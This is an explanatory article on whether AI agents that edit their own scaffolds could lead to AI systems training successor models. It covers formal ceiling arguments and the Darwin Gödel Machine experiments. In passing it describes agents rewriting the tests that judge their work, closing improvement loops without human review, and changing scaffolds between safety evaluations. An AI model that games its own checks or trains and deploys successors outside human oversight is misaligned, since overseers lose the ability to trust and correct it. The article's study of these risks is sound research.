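# Whether self-improving agent scaffolds lead to AI systems that train successor models

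## The two claims and the steps between them

An AI agent is a trained model together with the software that lets it act, which engineers call the scaffold or harness. The scaffold consists of the model's instructions, its stored notes, the tools it can call and the code that runs it in a loop. Researchers have built agents that edit their own scaffolds and then do later tasks better, without any change to the model. Some people see these agents as an early form of an AI system that trains its own more capable successors and puts them to work. Others think the two have little to do with each other. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because both are called recursive self-improvement, and partly because a lot has to happen to get from the first to the second.

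### What an agent consists of

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data, mostly text and code. It contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these weights by training the model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but is awkward to use. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a useful assistant by training it on example answers or rewarding it for good ones. After that, they usually release the model without changing the weights further.

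Such a model has no memory from one call to the next, and it does nothing except produce output. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, draw the line here: a bare model that someone invokes once is not an agent, and the same model in a loop with tools and memory is. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the agent as a pair:

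A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold, which in their account has four parts: prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as the code that schedules steps or enforces safety limits. They deliberately exclude the working state of the current task (the conversation so far, half-finished plans) from both, because it normally disappears when the task ends. They count a change as self-improvement only if the agent's own activity produces the signal that drives it and the change persists in θ or Σ.

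Suppose an agent fixes bugs in software, but its fixes keep breaking something else. After several failures, it writes a small program that finds a project's tests, runs them and prints only the ones that fail. It saves the program among its tools and adds a line to its instructions saying to run it before finishing. The agent still has the tool a week later, when it works on a different bug. If it had only run the tests by hand once, the benefit would have ended with that task. Two parts of Σ, the tools and the instructions, have changed while θ has not, so the agent has gone from (θ, Σ) to (θ, Σ′).

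An agent's experience can also be used to train its weights, which takes the agent from (θ, Σ) to (θ′, Σ). Ren and colleagues describe this route as slower, costlier and more stable, and scaffold changes as faster and easier to undo. But new weights don't necessarily make a successor. An agent can tune its own model to do slightly better on one kind of puzzle, or train a tiny unrelated model, without producing a model more capable overall than θ.

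### The claims, and six steps

The scaffold claim is that an agent can improve its own scaffold, from Σ to Σ′, so that it does later tasks better with the same model θ. The successor claim is that AI systems can train and deploy successor models with little or no human direction. A successor model is a newly trained model that is more capable overall than θ, the model driving the agent that trained it.

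The test-running tool supports the scaffold claim. It might support the successor claim a little as well, since training pipelines are software and an agent that breaks less code would presumably break less training code. To get all the way across, though, six conditions have to hold:

1. The scaffold gains last, and they hold on held-out tasks, which play no part in the improvement process and serve only to test its result.
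2. The gains make the agent better at machine-learning research.
3. The agent can run training that improves some model.
4. Its training recipe matches or beats the best human recipe at frontier scale, the scale of the largest current models, so that the new model surpasses the one driving the agent.
5. The new model does the next round better.
6. The system has the compute, the data and the permission to train and deploy.

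Researchers often leave step 1 untested, though it sounds modest. A test runner may work only for projects like those the agent practised on. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews the full text of 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of those 90, 60% report results on tasks that weren't used to select changes. Only 22% run the whole improvement loop two or more times and test the outcomes, so in most of the others the gain could have come from a lucky run. These figures cover only what the studies report, and an untested gain may still be real.

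The two claims are easiest to confuse at step 2. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability. Machine-learning research includes writing and debugging code, and a better scaffold plausibly helps with that. But it also includes deciding which experiments are worth a week of computing and telling real effects from noise, and a test runner doesn't help with either.

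Steps 3 and 4 differ mainly in scale and in competition. Students can improve a small model as an exercise, but at the frontier the agent's recipe has to compete with the work of large, well-funded teams. Matching that work is enough if the new model gets more compute and data than the old one did, because an equally good recipe will then normally give a better model. An agent could therefore satisfy step 4 without any original idea if somebody gave it a bigger budget, but step 4 would then already rely on step 6.

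Without step 5, there is one successor rather than a chain of them. Testing this step takes care because a later round starts from a better system and may look good for that reason alone. In their census, Chen and colleagues describe a swap test that avoids this problem by giving the earlier and later improvers (the procedures that propose changes) the same starting system and budget, then comparing what each produces. Of 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 make it from identical starting points at a matched budget. Even a real gain can be too small to keep the chain going, since improvements tend to get harder to find as models advance.

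Step 6 concerns permission rather than ability. A laboratory could own a system that satisfies the other five steps and still require a person to approve each training run.

Steps 1 and 2 matter only for the route that starts from self-edited scaffolds. A laboratory could reach step 3 with a scaffold written by its engineers and a model good enough to use it. So if self-edited scaffolds give only shallow gains, the argument from the scaffold claim to the successor claim fails, but the successor claim could still be true. Impressive scaffold results, in turn, provide little evidence about steps 4 to 6.

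### From Good to the Gödel machine

The successor claim is the older of the two. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, which could then design even better ones, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. He gave no algorithm for this process, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that he meant feedback in technology, not necessarily a program that rewrites its own code.

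Attempts to build such a system came later and were narrower. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO edited its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues cite a 1987 criticism that the program depended on its user to judge its outputs and prune unproductive rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about what he called "seed AI" in 2001 and 2007, focused on the system doing the improving. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes his definition of recursive self-improvement as expanding a system's capacity to improve, rather than merely raising its performance on tasks. This definition is close to step 5.

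Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the idea its strictest mathematical form. His machine starts with a program, p. One part of p deals with the environment and collects reward, and the other searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, whatever its designers know about the environment, a utility function (typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life) and p itself. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of p and a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving p as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of p, including the proof searcher.

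The comparison with "leaving p as it is" matters because an unchanged p would keep searching, so its value already accounts for every better rewrite it might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting, and Schmidhuber shows that it is globally optimal relative to the axioms and the available resources.

A machine that must prove a change is useful before making it will miss some improvements. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so this limit applies even with unlimited computing power. A realistic machine will also miss improvements it cannot prove in the time and memory it has. Nobody knows how to prove in advance that a new line in a prompt will help a network with billions of weights. Current systems run tests instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, still rewrites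 itself but uses benchmark scores in place of proofs.

Schmidhuber's design is a single program that can rewrite any part of itself. The split into θ and Σ came with foundation models. An agent that edits only Σ rewrites itself but leaves θ, its largest and most expensive part, unchanged, and the inherited vocabulary has no separate term for this partial rewriting.

### What the term covers now

As a result, the term "recursive self-improvement" has a very wide range of meanings. Leading AI companies disagree about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, with some counting any AI feedback on model improvement and others counting only AI that pursues that goal with full autonomy. *NeoHorse-1* (2026) defines the term as an iterative process in which an AI system improves its model, its scaffold or its improvement procedure. An agent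 that kept adding tools like the test runner would meet this definition. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that in work on software agents the term now covers loops that improve something outside a frozen model, and applies the same usage to robot skills.

A 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues classifies systems by what they improve and by the degree of loop closure, which means who validates the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite judges the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all of the surveyed papers fall in the human-on-the-loop group.

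The survey's main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, where it also modifies the evaluation criteria or the improvement process. The bug-fixing agent is a bounded case as long as the project's tests stay fixed. If the agent may also rewrite the tests, it moves toward the open-ended case, and passing them becomes weaker evidence that its fixes work.

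However, loop closure does not correspond to the two claims. An agent that writes, checks and keeps a test runner without human oversight has closed its loop but has not trained a model. A laboratory whose AI designed and ran an entire frontier training run, with a person signing off on the release, would still have a human on the loop, even though it would mostly satisfy the successor claim.

The other classification is a five-level scale from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the lowest level carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At the next level it chooses how to upgrade itself. Higher up it determines what new information or experience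 it needs and adapts after deployment, and at the top it persistently refines the methods that improve AI. Gains must outlast a single task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one reply doesn't qualify.

This scale tracks how much the system decides for itself. It is less useful for telling whether any weights changed, because *Compile Once, Run Cheap* places its own frozen-model loop at the first three levels. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades evidence instead of autonomy, and its top grade requires larger later gains from shared starting points, with matched resources and independent tests. This is essentially the swap test, and a scaffold-only system could also pass it.

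### Three positions

People who see scaffold improvement as an early stage of successor training argue that both follow the same process. A system proposes a change, tests it, keeps what works and builds on that, and in principle it shouldn't matter whether the change is to a prompt or to a training script. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, takes this view of its own work. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, the company describes two years of "practical milestones" towards recursive self-improvement and announces a laboratory for redesigning AI development with AI. Li (2026) reports that Sakana counts the Darwin Gödel Machine among the steps toward autonomous optimisation loops. Ren and colleagues give a more technical reason to see the two as continuous. Some of an agent's stored skills act on the agent itself, and such a skill can edit the scaffold or trigger an update of the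 weights. If the agent then improves that skill, it is changing part of the process that improves it.

The argument is good about the form of the loop, but we can infer much less from it about difficulty. An agent can test a new tool on a set of bugs in hours and repeat the test many times, but fully testing a frontier training recipe requires a run that few organisations can afford. Trial and error that works well for scaffolds may therefore be too expensive at step 4.

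The opposing view is that the model limits what any scaffold can get out of it, and that training a successor is a different kind of activity from improving a scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) states this in terms close to the notation above. It assumes that, for given weights, there is a maximum quality that any scaffold the model can construct could reach, and it calls this assumption plausible. Unbounded self-improvement would then have to raise that ceiling by changing the weights or the architecture. The paper also warns that frozen weights don't prove that progress will be smooth or will soon level off, because an agent that widens the range of scaffolds it can build may improve in jumps.

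In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls it "nonsense" that an AI will start generating better and better AIs by itself. He argues that evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have produced systems that improve through feedback for decades. The hard part, he says, is doing the research behind a more powerful successor autonomously, without relying on human expertise and physical infrastructure. A system would have to improve its own training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in real-world settings.

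Bentley was responding to an experiment in which an AI system trained a model and modestly improved it over four rounds. He therefore accepts something like step 3 and disputes steps 4 to 6, and his objection is stronger against agents that change only their scaffolds. He also sets a stricter standard than the successor claim does. A system that trained better models on chips that people designed and built would satisfy the claim as stated here but fail Bentley's test on hardware.

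The remaining position is that scaffolds matter indirectly, because better agents speed up laboratories that people still direct. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Der Spiegel (2026) reports a similar assessment, that a developer can write far more code than before but this is not yet genuine recursive self-improvement, since people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve and must check its work. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* stated in June 2026 that no AI system could design and build its own successor without significant human involvement. Laboratories that have since reported that AI does a growing share of the work still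 say people supervise it. Some researchers would like this arrangement to last. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues that humans and AI should improve together and that handing the whole process to AI without suitable guidance is dangerous.

Holders of this view treat the whole laboratory, including its staff, as the unit that improves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models it this way, with a feedback loop that runs through an entire research and development system and loses part of its gain along the way. Such a loop could speed up AI progress considerably while humans still handle part of steps 4 to 6. It could also gradually become what the successor claim describes, with no clear boundary between the two. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford, commenting to Live Science on the five-level scale, expects responsibility to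 be handed over gradually, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

The two positions are compatible. A fixed model could limit what its scaffold can do, and a better scaffold could still help people build the next model.

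## Formal arguments about what a fixed model can reach

The view that a model limits what its scaffold can do rests on a simple mathematical argument. Suppose an agent keeps revising something that is scored on a scale with a maximum. Each improvement leaves less room for further improvement, so the improvements cannot stay large forever. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, by Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez and two co-authors at the company OnCorps, turns this observation into a theorem and applies it to agents whose weights do not change. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to decide whether real agents satisfy its assumptions.

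### Why gains shrink below a ceiling

Let z₀ be the agent's first draft and V(z) the quality of a draft z, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent revises the draft in rounds, and round t raises the expected quality by at least some positive amount η_t (eta). After T rounds, the expected quality is therefore at least V(z₀) + η₁ + … + η_T. If no draft can score above a ceiling B, this total cannot exceed B however many rounds there are, so:

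η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V(z₀)

If quality has a ceiling and every round in an endless series improves it, the gains must approach zero, because infinitely many positive numbers can have a finite sum only if they approach zero. For example, a system with a starting quality of 0.20 and a ceiling of 0.50 can improve by at most 0.30 in total. Gains of 0.05 per round would reach the ceiling in six rounds, while gains that start at 0.15 and halve each round would approach it without ever reaching it.

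| After round | Quality with steady gains of 0.05 | Quality with gains that halve from 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.463 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.481 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.491 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| 7 | impossible | 0.498 |

The theorem limits the total gain but not its timing. In this example, at most thirty rounds can gain 0.01 or more, but those rounds need not come first. An agent could gain almost nothing for a hundred rounds and then gain 0.10 in one, so a long run of small gains doesn't show that it has reached its ceiling. The paper describes the result as "strict diminishing returns", which is a little stronger than what it proves, though it also states that it claims no rate.

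Running more agents doesn't raise the highest quality reachable on a given task. A coordinator that picks the best answer from several agents gets what the best of them could have reached alone, only sooner. Over many tasks, though, the coordinator can do better on average than any one agent. If one agent fixes only the first of two bugs and another fixes only the second, a coordinator that can recognise a working fix gets both. The paper's result doesn't cover this because it compares the highest quality each agent can reach on any input, not the average over tasks.

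Without a way to recognise good answers, the coordinator has to take a vote, and a majority vote works only on tasks that fewer than half of the agents fail. The paper checked this with 30 agents, produced by running two models from one company with three kinds of feedback, five times each. On 23 of the 55 tasks, at least half of the agents failed, and on at least one task all 30 failed.

### Two assumptions about the weights

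To apply the theorem to self-improving agents, the paper splits the agent into fixed weights and a changeable scaffold, like the pair (θ, Σ), and makes two assumptions.

The growth assumption is that rewriting Σ can enlarge the set of changes the agent can reach while θ stays the same. The paper's example is an agent stuck on a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The agent can't tell whether its fixes work, so it writes a small script that isolates the test. It can then check fixes that it couldn't check before.

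The ceiling assumption, described earlier, is that no scaffold the model can construct will exceed some maximum quality, V\*(θ). Substituting V\*(θ) for B in the theorem gives the corollary that quality levels off at or below V\*(θ) when the weights are fixed.

Progress can still come in jumps. Suppose V\*(θ) is 0.50, but the agent cannot get past 0.30 without its isolation script. Its performance rises from 0.20 to nearly 0.30 and stalls, then starts rising again once it writes the script. A ceiling estimated from the stall alone would be far too low. The authors see a gap in safety testing. AI companies' safety frameworks already test models with good scaffolds, but they mostly schedule new tests around training, and an agent could rewrite its scaffold between tests.

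The growth assumption is hard to state precisely, though it is plausible because tools clearly extend what a model can do. If the agent could write the script all along, then the fixes the script made possible were arguably within reach from the start, in two steps instead of one. The authors admit that they have no principled test for where ordinary reasoning ends and a new tool begins.

The argument depends almost entirely on the ceiling assumption. On a scale that stops at 1, this assumption is partly true by definition, because any set of scores has a least upper bound, but that bound could be 1. The proof doesn't address the interesting question of whether V\*(θ) is well below what a better model could reach. According to the paper, nobody has measured either assumption. Measuring V\*(θ) would require knowing the best scaffold the model could ever build, whereas any actual scaffold gives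 only a lower bound.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* cites an experiment by Hui Xue and Fan Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat prescribed improvement pipelines when the model was strong but lost to them when it was of medium strength. The result gives some indirect support to the idea that a scaffold helps only as far as the model allows, but it doesn't show where that limit is.

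### When the scaffold can start a training run

The ceiling argument also holds only if the scaffold doesn't change the model's weights. But one of the scaffold's tools could be a command that starts a training run.

In the simplest case, the agent trains its own weights. The authors discuss SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data and then learns from it. Each update replaces θ with θ′, so the ceiling V\*(θ) no longer applies, and the new one may be higher or lower. SEAL's performance on earlier tasks declined as updates accumulated, so this route also has a limit, but from a different cause.

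The more important case for the successor claim is an agent that trains a different model. The agent's own weights never change, so it remains a fixed-model agent throughout. If we count the new model as part of the scaffold, because the agent built it and can call it as a tool, then V\*(θ) must be at least as high as the performance of the best model the agent could train, and the ceiling no longer separates scaffold improvement from successor training. If we leave the new model out, V\*(θ) may be low, but it limits only the old agent. Either way, the argument doesn't rule out an agent training a better model than the one it runs on.

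The sustained-gain half of the paper's central result describes what runaway improvement would require. If the reachable set grows enough to keep every gain at or above some fixed c > 0, then expected quality after T rounds is at least V(z₀) + cT, which eventually passes any limit. The algebra is correct, but the proposition uses the same quality score as before, and that score can't exceed 1, so no agent can meet the condition, however fast its reachable set grows. For example, an agent that starts at 0.20 and gains 0.05 per round reaches 1 after sixteen rounds and can't improve in the seventeenth.

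The sustained-gain half therefore needs a score with no upper limit, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second. The proof that gains must shrink does not apply to such a score because, as the authors acknowledge, it depends on a bounded one. For unbounded scores they offer only informal reasons to expect a plateau, for example that an agent will overfit a fixed set of tests or that the remaining errors will be harder to fix.

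Similarly, any benchmark with a maximum score will eventually show shrinking gains, even if each model tested on it trained a far more capable successor. A curve that flattens near 100% is therefore weak evidence that improvement has slowed.

### Shrinking gains in practice

The paper's benchmark study also looked for shrinking gains in real agents. An agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a public collection of reported issues in open-source software. It ran on one of two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Sonnet. Between rounds, it received either no feedback, its previous patch, or its previous patch and the tests that still failed. Each combination of problem, model and feedback type was run five times, for a total of 1,650 runs.

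The score was the share of tests that passed. In the three rounds after the first attempt, the best score so far rose by an average of 0.097, 0.036 and then 0.033 with Haiku, and by 0.156, 0.068 and then 0.029 with Sonnet. At most 2.9% of rounds made the code worse. Sonnet passed every test on 71–75% of problems, compared with 29–38% for Haiku. The type of feedback had no detectable effect, but the study had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

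These numbers fit the theorem, but a ceiling isn't needed to explain them. The averages include problems the agent had already solved, which can only add zeros, and the problems still unsolved are the harder ones. In the runs with test feedback, 113 of Sonnet's 275 attempts still had room to improve before the first revision, but only 49 did before the third. The loop also stopped as soon as a problem passed, so those problems had no later rounds. In addition, the paper's own scoring program initially rejected known-correct fixes for 23 of 50 problems, and the set rebuilt afterwards is probably easier than the full benchmark.

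A more basic limitation is that the agent revised patches with the same tools in every round and never rewrote its scaffold. The experiment is therefore relevant to how repeated revision generally progresses, but it doesn't test the growth assumption.

The other dataset comes from 401 sessions of AI-assisted work at an enterprise software company. A session is a run of saved changes, called commits, that are less than four hours apart and list an AI as co-author. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines changed per commit fell over the session. In a fitted model, each commit was about 0.77 times the size of the previous one.

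Programmers showed much the same pattern before they had AI tools. In 9,395 sessions from 2021 and 2022, the corresponding factor was 0.86. People tend to make big changes first and polish later, so their work can look like an agent running out of useful changes even without a fixed set of reachable changes.

The paper also includes a more specific test of its theory. If a stronger model can reach more, its sessions should presumably keep a larger share of what they write. The paper compares Sonnet with Opus, a more capable Claude model, by dividing the net change in lines by the total number of lines added or deleted. The ratio was about 0.55 for both models. This isn't strong evidence against the theory, because developers chose which model to use for each job, and line counts don't measure whether code works.

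Since none of this identifies a cause, the authors propose an experiment that might, although they have not run it. It would hold the model fixed and compare four scaffolds:

- no tools
- the ability to run tests
- the ability to search or retrieve code as well
- the ability to write new tools during a run and keep them

Each scaffold would get the same problems and run every round, even after an attempt passed. The experimenters would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of problems that at least one of many attempts solves. If the theory is right, coverage should level off with each of the simpler scaffolds, and at a higher level when a tool extends what the model can reach. Only the tool-writing scaffold should be able to raise its own plateau during a run. If coverage were the same for all four, the growth assumption would be false for these scaffolds.

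The experiment would be a good test of growth, but it would reveal less about V\*(θ). Even if the agent plateaued with the tool-writing scaffold, a better scaffold might get further with the same weights.

### Information from outside the model

Another line of theory holds fixed the information an agent can consult, instead of its weights. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) asks which yes-or-no problems such an agent could ever solve, with no limit on time or memory. The agent may rewrite its solver, its tests and even the procedure that improves them. Lu proves that if each rewrite is a computation that uses only this information, the agent can decide only those problems that some fixed program with access to the same information can decide correctly on every input. This is because a single program could simulate the whole process, treating every new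 version of the agent as data.

The theory treats weights as finite data and training as a computation, so an agent that trains a successor using only A stays inside C(A), as does one that edits its prompts. An outside source can change this. Lu gives the example of an agent that only forwards questions to an outside source, E. If E answers questions that no program could answer using A alone, connecting the agent to E extends what it can solve without changing its code. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses fixed models, but Lu notes that this does not establish that its resources are fixed if the environment supplies further information.

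The ceiling depends on what the agent can consult as well as on its weights, since a scaffold may search the web, run experiments, ask a person or call a stronger model. V\*(θ, E) would therefore be more accurate than V\*(θ), where E is whatever the agent can consult. This complicates the ceiling argument because E can improve while θ and Σ stay the same.

In Lu's strict sense, a finite document can't extend C(A), because a program could contain it. In practice, one document with the right training trick could matter enormously. The theory doesn't measure this kind of difference, because C(A) includes problems that would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. An agent could keep adding answers to a stored table and become faster on more and more inputs without leaving C(A). Lu therefore warns against reading the theorem as a limit on the size or speed of practical gains. The theorem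 also gives no reason to rank model updates above scaffold updates.

Some information does have to come from outside. Suppose a person privately chooses one of two goals, and everything the agent can observe looks the same either way. The agent cannot work out the choice by reasoning, but it can learn it from one truthful message and then work alone. Lu does not conclude from this that every useful improvement requires a human.

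Lu's main results concern when an agent can stop relying on a teacher, and they are also relevant to agents that test their own tools. For example, a hidden rule might add up certain of the last three binary digits of a number and report whether the sum is odd. If a teacher gives the answers for 3, 5 and 6, two rules fit all three answers but disagree about 1, so an agent could pass every test with the wrong rule. If the teacher gives the answer for 1 instead of 6, only one rule fits.

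We can choose good test inputs here because we know the form of the rule. Lu proves that no general procedure can derive a sufficient set of tests from arbitrary program code. An agent must therefore know something about its task in advance or accept some risk of error. Stable predictions don't reliably show that the agent has tested enough. In one set of Lu's simulations, a solver that stopped once its predictions had settled exceeded a 2% error target in 193 of 600 trials.

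### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes an agent that gets better at its tasks from one that also gets better at improving itself. In weak self-improvement, a system raises its performance but keeps essentially the same algorithm, and the gains shrink once it has found the easy improvements. In strong, or recursive, self-improvement, each version is better than the original at improving later versions, which is close to Yudkowsky's definition and to step 5. Both differ from self-modification, as when a computer virus rewrites its code to avoid detection without getting better at its job.

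Yampolskiy illustrates the weak kind with a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own source code. It might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, and stop improving a few rounds later. The program runs faster, but it still has only the methods for speeding up code that it started with.

Extra hardware doesn't count as recursive improvement either. A system that buys more memory of the same type has not become better at improving itself, though one that engineers a faster type of memory might have. So an agent that satisfies step 4 only because it has a larger budget produces a successor model without strong self-improvement.

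Self-improvement can be strong or weak whether it changes the scaffold or the weights. An agent with a fixed model could improve how it searches for new tools and so find better ones, which would be strong self-improvement. It would be weak self-improvement if a laboratory's AI trained one better model with a procedure that never improved.

The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument Yampolskiy summarises, gives a formal reason to expect a chain of successors. If an AI can produce a slightly more capable AI, and greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next one, then repeating the process leads to superintelligence. The induction is valid, so the dispute is about whether the proportionality assumption holds. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, ten generations multiply capability by about 2.6, and the growth has no upper limit.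 If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, capability stays below 1.22 times its starting value. Economic models of research productivity are attempts to estimate which pattern is closer to reality.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) places nearly all current language-model agents at the weak level. It reports that most self-improvement loops level off quickly and that even sophisticated ones depend on external benchmarks.

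Zhang and colleagues also propose their own threshold. They use Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can work with a description of its own code, to construct a program that simulates and modifies itself. They suggest that fully autonomous self-improvement may require a similar ability. An agent that can edit only Σ would not meet this threshold because it can't modify θ.

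However, the theorem proves only that such programs exist, and the authors present the threshold for language models as a hypothesis. Training a successor may not require this ability, since human researchers train capable models without a complete description of their own brains.

### Which of the six steps theory can settle

By definition, a successor model has newly trained weights, so scaffold edits alone can't produce one. The scaffold claim therefore leads to the successor claim only through step 3, where an agent runs training. None of these results rules out that step, since V\*(θ) doesn't limit a separately trained model and Lu's theorem allows for training. But whether a particular agent can run training successfully is an empirical question.

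The same is true of steps 1, 2 and 4. On step 1, theory can show that gains on a bounded score must eventually shrink, but not whether they carry over to held-out tasks. The results leave step 2 open because none of them describes what machine-learning research requires. Step 4 involves comparing an agent's training recipe with the best human one, and the results provide no way to do that.

The formal arguments conflict on step 5. If proportionality holds, Chalmers's argument implies that gains will stay large enough to keep the chain going, whereas a ceiling implies that they will eventually become too small. Neither argument includes evidence for its assumption.

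Step 6 is partly about permission, which a theorem can't settle. For the rest, Lu's theory suggests counting the help a system receives when people build it, while it learns and when it runs. A teacher's earlier help still counts after the teacher is removed. If engineers chose the goal, supplied the data and wrote the tests for an AI that then trained a model unaided, their work still counts toward the human direction the system needed.

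## Experiments in which agents improve their own scaffolds

Researchers have mostly used coding agents to test whether an agent with a fixed model can find scaffold changes that help on new tasks. A coding agent's scaffold is itself a program, so the agent can work on it much as it would on any other.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and three co-authors published in 2024, was an early attempt. One program uses a language model to generate solutions, and the system revises that program according to how useful the solutions are. In 2025, Maxime Robeyns and two co-authors built the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a single agent that both solves coding problems and rewrites its own code. At about the same time, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a similar agent that also keeps an archive of its earlier versions, any of which can become the starting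 point for a new one. Most later papers compare their methods with it.

### The loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with a deliberately crude agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stay fixed throughout. The agent has one tool that runs shell commands and another that displays or overwrites whole files, so it has to write out an entire file to change one line with the second tool.

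The system then runs for 80 iterations, and each iteration goes as follows:

1. The system chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, including the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
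4. The system tests the new agent on benchmark tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

In step 1, the system favours agents that score well and have few children. Each agent gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. A childless agent that solves 50% of tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, and the two have roughly the same chance. The search can therefore go back to an old, mediocre version when the current best leads nowhere.

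Testing takes place in stages to save money. Each new agent gets 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On the main benchmark, agents that solve over 40% of these and rank in the top two get another 140. Even so, one run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

The agents could rewrite their tools, prompts and workflow, but not the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the tests. They also had no control over the step in which o1 proposed what to improve, so an agent that modified itself was carrying out another model's suggestion. The loop did not change any model's weights. Zhang and colleagues envision "agents that can rewrite their own training scripts", including scripts that train a new foundation model, but they add, "we do not show that in this paper". They left it for later because training such models takes a lot of computing power and would have made the system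 much more complicated.

### Where the gains came from

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the test tasks and the best agent in the final archive solved 50.0%. The other benchmark, Polyglot, has programming exercises in six languages. There the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. (During the Polyglot tests the agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, which was faster, while Claude still made the changes to the code.)

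The gain on the full benchmark is about a third smaller than the gain on the 50 tasks. We should expect some drop whenever someone picks the top scorer out of dozens of agents on a small set of tasks, because part of its lead is luck.

The changes were sensible and fairly ordinary. One agent could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. Its descendant then replaced the overwriting command with one that swaps a given piece of text for another and makes no change if the text appears more than once. Other changes let agents make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best, or take earlier attempts into account when trying again. Some of these changes improve the score partly by spending more. According to the paper, the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, though the most expensive weren't always the best.

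To find out which parts of the loop mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

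When the starting agent made every change and its descendants only took the tests, the best score on SWE-bench Verified still reached 39.0%. That is 19 of the 30 points the full system gained, without any agent having to get better at making improvements. The self-referential part of the system therefore accounts for about 11 points on SWE-bench Verified and 10 on Polyglot. These estimates are uncertain because the only reported repeat runs are for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A run of the full system cost $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-improvement or without the archive.

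The archive made a bigger difference. Without it, an agent that damages its own tools passes the damage on, and the search has no earlier version to return to. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have dropped both.

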